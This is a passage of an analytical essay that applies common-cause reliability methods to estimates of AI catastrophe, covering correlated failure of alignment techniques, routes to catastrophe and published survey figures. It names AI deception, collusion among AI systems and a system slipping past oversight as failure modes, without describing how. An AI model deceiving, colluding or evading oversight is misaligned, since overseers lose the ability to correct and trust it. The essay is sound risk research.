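Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition that gives a technique a "non-negligible chance" of failing, so their table doesn't distinguish a 5% chance from a 95% chance. Calculating β from the table would also require the probability that each failure mode holds, the chance that it disables each vulnerable technique if it does, and the chance that a technique fails for reasons of its own. O'Connor and Mosleh's causal alpha factors provide most of these numbers for pumps, using failure records, but every number for alignment techniques would have to come from judgement.

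This example uses invented numbers and four of the failure modes: early deception, collusion, checking work being no easier than doing it, and bad generalisation. Suppose each mode has a 10% chance of holding, independently of the others. A mode that holds disables each technique vulnerable to it with probability 50%, again independently, and the techniques cannot fail in any other way.

Each failure mode then leaves a vulnerable technique working with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. RLAIF is vulnerable to all four, so it works with probability 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, and fails with probability 18.5%. The same is true of weak-to-strong generalisation. A failure mode to which both are vulnerable leaves both working with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5², or 0.925, so both survive all four with probability 0.925⁴, or 73.2%. The chance that both fail is therefore

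1 − 0.815 − 0.815 + 0.732 = 10.3%.

Solving the exact common-cause formula for c, with q at 18.5% and a joint failure probability of 10.3%, gives 9.4%, so β is 9.4/18.5, or 0.51. The same calculation for debate and representation engineering, which share only one failure mode, bad generalisation, gives a much smaller c.

| | RLAIF and weak-to-strong | Debate and representation engineering |
|---|---|---|
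| Each technique fails | 18.5% and 18.5% | 14.3% and 9.8% |
| Both fail | 10.3% | 3.3% |
| Both would fail if independent | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Probability of a shared cause (c) | 9.4% | 2.4% |
| β | 0.51 for each | 0.17 and 0.25 |

On these numbers, the second pair is about a third as likely to fail together, which supports Dung and Mai's suggestion. Part of this advantage disappears if deception and collusion always occur together. The chance that debate and representation engineering both fail then rises from 3.3% to 5.3%, even though the table's ratings and each technique's own failure probability stay the same.

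Of the missing numbers, the chance that a failure mode disables a technique has the most effect on β in this example. For RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation, lowering that chance from 50% to 25% reduces β from 0.51 to 0.24, and raising it to 100% makes β 1. Doubling the probability of every failure mode to 20% leaves β at 0.51, although the chance that both techniques fail rises from 10% to 21%. Adding a 10% chance that each technique fails for reasons of its own would reduce β from 0.51 to 0.35.

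So β for two techniques with the same weaknesses is roughly the chance that a shared weakness, if it arises, defeats both. Experiments could narrow that number down for some failure modes. For example, researchers could train a small model to fake good behaviour, apply several techniques to many copies of it and count how many techniques fail on the same copy. It is harder to establish whether the count would hold for far more capable systems.

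### The same table for routes

A similar table could have routes to catastrophe as its rows and defeaters as its columns. A defeater with "blocks" in many rows lowers the danger. The table below shows one plausible set of entries for Sienicki and Sienicki's four routes.

| Route | Low technical plateau | Lasting ban on the research | AI does what its operators intend | Oversight catches systems with destructive goals |
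|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous misalignment | blocks | blocks if everyone complies | blocks | blocks |
| Human misuse | blocks unless weaker systems are enough | partly, because criminals may ignore it | does not block | mostly does not block |
| Organisational failure | blocks | blocks if everyone complies | partly | partly |
| Competitive deployment | blocks | partly, because rivals may cheat | partly | partly |

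As before, only the plateau comes near to being a common-mode defeater.

Calculating a probability of catastrophe from a table of this size takes 24 numbers: a probability for each defeater, a probability to replace each phrase, and the chance that each route is blocked for separate reasons. As an example with only two of the defeaters, suppose a low plateau has a 20% chance and blocks every route. Independently, AI has a 50% chance of doing what its operators intend, which always blocks misalignment, blocks organisational failure and competitive deployment half the time each, and never blocks misuse. Each route also has a 60% chance of being blocked for separate reasons.

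- With the plateau, all four routes are blocked.
- Without the plateau but with obedient AI, misalignment is blocked, misuse is blocked with probability 0.6, and each of the other two with probability 0.8. Together that is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 38%.
- With neither, all four have to be blocked separately, which has probability 0.6⁴, or 13%.

The chance that all four are blocked is 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.13), or 41%, so the chance of catastrophe is 59%.

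Two people who disagree can now change one entry at a time. If AI systems sometimes refuse to help with misuse, so that alignment, which has a 50% chance, also blocks that route half the time, the chance of catastrophe falls to 54%. If instead the plateau is too high to stop misuse, which is then blocked only 60% of the time, the chance rises to 67%. A month spent on one entry would therefore be best spent on the capability that misuse requires, which a single β would not have shown.

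Almost everything in such a table remains opinion, including the probabilities and the lists of routes and defeaters, but some entries are easier to test than others. Researchers can test whether present systems help people without expertise do dangerous things, which would inform the entry for plateaus and misuse. The probability that progress will stop at a given level is much harder to test in advance.

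The oil and gas records suggest that designers underestimated how often their valves and sensors would fail together. If people make the same mistake about AI safeguards, they will underestimate the chance of catastrophe, but if they make it about routes to catastrophe, they will overestimate that chance, because they will have overlooked obstacles that the routes share. There is no strong reason to assume that engineers' habits carry over to either case. Hauge and colleagues could find the mistake because they had records of hundreds of device failures.

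## What published estimates of AI catastrophe can supply

Every number in the table of routes and defeaters was invented, but published estimates of AI catastrophe may supply some of the real ones, at least as opinions. The exact formula needs a probability for each route and one number that links the routes, either c itself or a conditional probability that determines c. Most published estimates give only a single total, which supplies neither the route probabilities nor the linking number.

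### Four layers in a chain

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, comes closer because it calculates its total from conditional probabilities. Its layers are the four survival stories: technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. The paper defines survival as lasting for thousands of years. It counts extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, but not a world that AI governs while leaving people mostly free.

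The chance of destruction is the product of each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier layers have failed. Cappelen and colleagues calculate it using the estimates of several imaginary people, without committing to any one set. The table gives the probability each person assigns to each layer working if the earlier ones have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
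|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues also describe someone who gives each of the four layers a 5% to 25% chance of working. That person should put the chance of destruction between 32% and 81%. The paper gives 24% for the lower end, which is the result for five layers.

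They conclude that the risk is at least 5%. If a plateau is at most 80% likely, there is at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI, and alignment or oversight must then work at least 75% of the time to keep the risk at or below 5%. The arithmetic is correct, but the 80% is a judgement. If a plateau were 90% likely, alignment or oversight would need to work only 50% of the time.

### The same form as the Greek letters

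For four pumps, the chance that one cause disables all of them is Qₜ × β × γ × δ, which is one pump's failure probability times the conditional chances that the same cause also disables a second, a third and a fourth. The chain of survival stories has the same form, with one failure followed by three conditional ones. The survival stories, like the pumps, are layers of protection, so a shared cause of failure makes catastrophe more likely.

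The chain is more general than the Greek letters. It needs no symmetry assumption, because each layer has its own number, and it covers failures for any reason. The Greek letters cover only failures from a single shared cause, so an analyst has to add the separate failures afterwards.

The estimate from Cappelen and colleagues is much less useful for measuring dependence. An engineer measures how strongly two pumps' failures are linked by comparing the probability that one fails, given that the other has failed, with its overall probability of failure. Cappelen and colleagues define each survival story so that it presupposes the failure of the earlier ones, which leaves no overall probability to compare with. One person may give oversight a 50% chance of success because they think the failure of alignment lowers it from 80%, while another may give it 50% because they think the two are unrelated.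 If both also give each of the other three stories 50%, they get the same 6.25% probability of catastrophe.

The chain can also be read in terms of routes to catastrophe, where it is good for one barrier to block several routes. Cappelen and colleagues define the technical plateau strictly, so that it rules out destruction both by rogue AI and by terrorists using AI. Either plateau is then a common-mode defeater, and c is the chance that at least one of them holds. This chance is 75% for the moderate optimist, 28% for the alignment fan and 19% for the pessimist, so the probability of catastrophe is at most 25%, 72% and 81% respectively.

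The paper therefore supplies c, but only for hypothetical people. It gives no probability for any individual route, because Cappelen and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether destruction would come through weapons, a virus or gradual economic displacement. Alignment and oversight together take the place of rⁿ, the chance that every route is blocked without a plateau, which is 75% for the moderate optimist. These figures are enough to calculate the total risk, but not how adding a seventh route would change it.

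### Survival stories missing from the list

Dung, co-author of the table of alignment techniques, objects that a list of survival stories may be incomplete, which would make the estimate of catastrophe too high. In one missing story, many superhuman systems exist, plenty of them misaligned, but none can take over because the others would stop it. Adding an entry for "all other survival stories" doesn't help much, since nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of.

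Dung's remedy is to treat the survival chain as an upper bound and to build a lower bound from stories of destruction. If the lower bound is higher than the upper one, at least one of the estimates is wrong. The test is useful, but adding up destruction stories brings back the original difficulty. Dung says the probability of each story has to be conditional on the others, and a list of routes doesn't include those conditional probabilities.

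Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they accept the upper bound in principle and are happy to add a fifth story, but doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare the problem to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. A list of the obvious reasons for staying away (illness, a better party, a cancelled babysitter) is incomplete, but the friend will rarely stay away for a reason not on the list.

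A list of excuses for missing a party is reliable because people have been to many parties, but a list of survival stories is not based on any such experience.

Grossi shows how much the unknown part could matter. Adding a fifth, catch-all layer with a 50% chance of success to the moderate optimist's estimate cuts the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%. If the catch-all contained four separate stories at 50% each, the risk would fall to 0.39%. Nobody knows how many stories it contains, so Grossi concludes that it can't be given a sensible number or range.

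The total is an upper bound only if the conditional probabilities for the listed layers are right, and those can be too optimistic. Splitting oversight into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't had already raised the risk from 6.25% to 9.4%. Grossi adds a third kind of oversight, a ban on research, which is a crude way of controlling dangerous systems and is assumed to have failed too. If the three kinds have equal weight, only a third of oversight's 50% chance of success remains, and the risk rises to 10.4%.

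The published replies don't answer this calculation, and one makes it more pressing. To show that their list covers most cases, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne broaden their definition of oversight to include *scalable oversight*, in which people use AI systems they trust to check more capable ones. Grossi expects this kind of oversight to fail along with alignment. It might still work if some systems were aligned and others weren't.

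### When one layer changes another

The original paper describes the challenges to the four stories as structurally independent. But Cappelen and colleagues grant that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap, since AI systems in conflict with humanity would be harder to both align and control.

They also describe a case of negative dependence, in which successful oversight makes a cultural plateau less likely. In 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. In Grossi's example, trying for a ban makes later oversight less likely to succeed, because research loses its funding and a powerful system arrives anyway, when the methods for controlling it are out of date.

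An estimator could include both effects in the conditional probabilities, but would then need a separate chain for each policy. Cappelen and colleagues similarly suggest in a footnote that the probability of doom given a particular strategy may matter more for decisions than the overall probability.

Routes can also be negatively correlated. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting access to the best models may help against some dangers while making concentration of power more likely, and that spreading access widely does the reverse. If two routes each have a 20% probability and never occur together, the total probability is 40%, compared with 36% if they are independent.

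Vredenburgh questions whether a technical plateau would block every route to catastrophe. Some risks build up gradually, as when banks run down their reserves until a small shock brings down the system. Widespread use of fairly ordinary AI could weaken institutions in the same way. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that, on their definition, AI has not plateaued if it could cause extinction over centuries. That definition keeps the plateau a common-mode defeater, but a plateau that low is less likely, so anyone who accepts the definition should lower c.

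### Soares's list and the outside variables

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (So8res, 2022) puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90%. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Soares lists about 15 things that have to go right, including that a leading developer has enough time to align its system before rivals catch up, that researchers foresee every lethal problem, and that managers can tell a real solution from a fake one under pressure. Each item that goes wrong is a route to ruin. If each had an 80% chance of going right and they were independent, the chance of all 15 going right would be about 3.5%.

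Soares treats the items as correlated, mainly through how competent humanity is, and accepts that listing more problems can't push the chance of survival below the chance of being wrong about that competence. This is the ceiling of 1 − c on the chance of ruin, so a 90% chance of ruin implies that c is at most 10%.

Competence probably doesn't rule out failure entirely, though. If a competent world got each of the 15 items right 99% of the time, it would get them all right 86% of the time. At 95% per item, that falls to 46%. On this reading, Soares's lower bound on the probability of survival is somewhat too high.

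One reader objected that the post describes a model in which many things can go wrong, but gives no reason to rule out factors outside the model that could make it inapplicable. Deep learning could stall for decades, chips could stop improving, regulation could cripple research, or alignment could turn out to be easy. The reader drew a comparison with perpetual motion machines. People are confident that nobody will build one because the laws of physics forbid it, and a long list of ways a design might fail would be a much weaker reason.

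The objection amounts to saying that c is larger than Soares allows. A second reader gave less than 5% to a wall lasting decades, less than 10% to regulation that comes in time, and less than 10% to easy alignment, and expected slower chips to cause only a delay of some years. If all three probabilities were at their limits and independent, c would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 23%, and the probability of ruin could not exceed 77%. These are upper limits, so they don't refute Soares, but a probability of ruin above 90% requires c to be below 10%, less than half of that 23%.

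Evidence since 2022 has counted against the wall more than against any other outside variable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30%, but even that allows for progress that a wall lasting decades would probably prevent. By mid-2026, the best of the 67 models in Chen's test solved about 84% of its competition mathematics problems.

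This lowers c in two ways. A long stall looks less likely after four years of rapid progress, and a stall that began now would block fewer routes because today's systems would remain. It could still prevent the development of systems that could overpower humanity, but it would do little to prevent misuse that needs only present systems.

Regulation has moved in the other direction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey that closed in June 2026, in which the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Restricting a release is a much weaker measure than stopping research, so most of that 50% can't count towards c.

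### Forecasts with half the numbers

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to each have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A million deaths or a loss of more than 100 billion dollars counts as catastrophic, which is a fairly low threshold. The panel estimated each risk separately and gave no joint probabilities. At exactly 10% each, the chance that at least one of the 18 catastrophes happens is 85% if they are independent and 10% if they always happen together.

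The Forecasting Research Institute's survey has the opposite gap. Experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant, while with rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. These are the median expert's answers.

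| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Slow progress removes about four fifths of the risk by 2100, as one would expect from a delay after which progress may resume. If it were a common-mode defeater, blocking every route at once, the middle column would contain zeros. The survey gives no separate figures for misuse, misalignment or other routes, so we can't tell from it whether slow progress blocks them together or one by one.

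Turning these into a total requires the probability of each kind of progress. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in the first wave of the same survey, the average expert gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid progress. If the risk in the remaining 49% of cases is between 2% and 10%, the total risk by 2100 is between 3.8% and 7.8%. This range is approximate because the question asked what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match, which is not quite a probability, and because medians don't combine exactly in this way.

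Older surveys are conditional in another sense. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, assuming AI that outperforms humans at every task. That assumption excludes a plateau, so someone who gives 10% under it and thinks a plateau is 30% likely has an overall estimate of 7%.

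Some published totals also assume independence with little comment. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) contains a scenario with inputs of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and a result of 0.38%. That equals 0.2 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), so the paper apparently treats the last two inputs as probabilities of independent alternatives. If those two events always occurred together, the result would be 0.2%. The paper describes its inputs as rough guesses.

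### What a total reveals about dependence

Researchers could infer the dependence between routes from a survey that doesn't ask about it. If the same people estimated the probability that each route leads to catastrophe and the probability that at least one does, c would be the only unknown left in the exact formula.

The two panels give a rough example. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage at 62% by 2050, and gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it came, would come by 2031. Multiplying these gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. Combined with 18 risks at 10% each, that would make c about 0.84, close to the maximum of 0.9. The high value more likely arises because the two panels disagree about how dangerous AI is, or understood the questions differently. Asking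 a single panel both questions would remove most of that doubt.

In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored 169 participants in a 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters, people with proven forecasting records, did about equally well. It is still unknown how accuracy over three years relates to accuracy about catastrophe this century.

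### Asking experts about dependence

The direct method is to ask for c: "How likely is it that some condition blocks all of these routes?" The indirect method is to ask how learning about one route would change the estimate for another. Reliability analysts have good reasons to prefer the indirect method. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) includes advice to ask experts only about things that somebody could observe, which excludes correlations and β, and to ask both with and without hypothetical data.

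An expert's separate answers may be inconsistent with each other. In an example in *Incorporating Expert Opinion on Observable Quantities into Statistical Models* (2023), an expert judges how strongly each pair of four quantities moves together, which takes six answers. Five of them limit what the sixth can be, and the fitted model had to raise one above the value the expert gave. The paper proposes showing experts the range their other answers allow and letting them reconsider.

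Experts also avoid extreme numbers. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, specialists marked their answers on a scale labelled with both words and figures. They liked having both and used the words when they were unsure, but they read "improbable" as 5% or less, while the scale put it at around 15%. The scale had little room for values near 0 or 1, and the specialists never seemed to want to use them. Estimates for routes to catastrophe require such values. Three models with equal correlations gave answers of 90%, 97% and 99.7% to the question about the sixth route.

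There is little evidence on how accurately experts judge dependence. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, by Werner, Bedford and colleagues, systematically reviews the large literature on methods for eliciting these judgements. No method is clearly the best, and researchers have done little to score the judgements against what happened. Such scoring isn't possible for AI catastrophe.

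### One set of answers

Suppose an expert accepts the panel's 10% for each of the 18 risks, treated as routes, so that q is 0.9. Under the exact formula, the probability that the second route is blocked if the first one is then determines everything else.

| Route 2 blocked, if route 1 is blocked | Route 2 blocked, if route 1 is open | c | At least one of 18 leads to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
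| 90% | 90% | 0 | 85% |
| 91% | 81% | 0.47 | 51% |
| 92% | 72% | 0.64 | 36% |
| 94% | 54% | 0.78 | 22% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 10% |

The quantity in the first column is a poor one to ask experts to estimate, because independence and complete dependence are only ten percentage points apart. Moving from 90% to 91% cuts the risk from 85% to 51%, and no expert can judge that finely.

The second column works much better. If route 1 is open, no common-mode defeater holds, so the chance that route 2 is blocked is r. If the expert answers 75%, c is (0.9 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75), or 0.6, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.4 × (1 − 0.75¹⁸), or 40%. An answer of 76% would have given 41%.

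Asked directly, the expert puts c, the chance of a condition that blocks all 18 routes, at 25%. That makes r 0.87 and the chance of catastrophe 69%. This conflicts with the expert's earlier answer of 75%, which should have been 87% if the expert believes c is 25%.

One of the answers may be a slip, which the expert can correct. But the expert may stand by both, explaining that learning a route is open would also make successful alignment seem less likely, and that alignment would block many of the routes but not all. In that case the formula with a single common-mode defeater is too simple, the chance of catastrophe is between 40% and 69%, and the next question should be which routes alignment would block.
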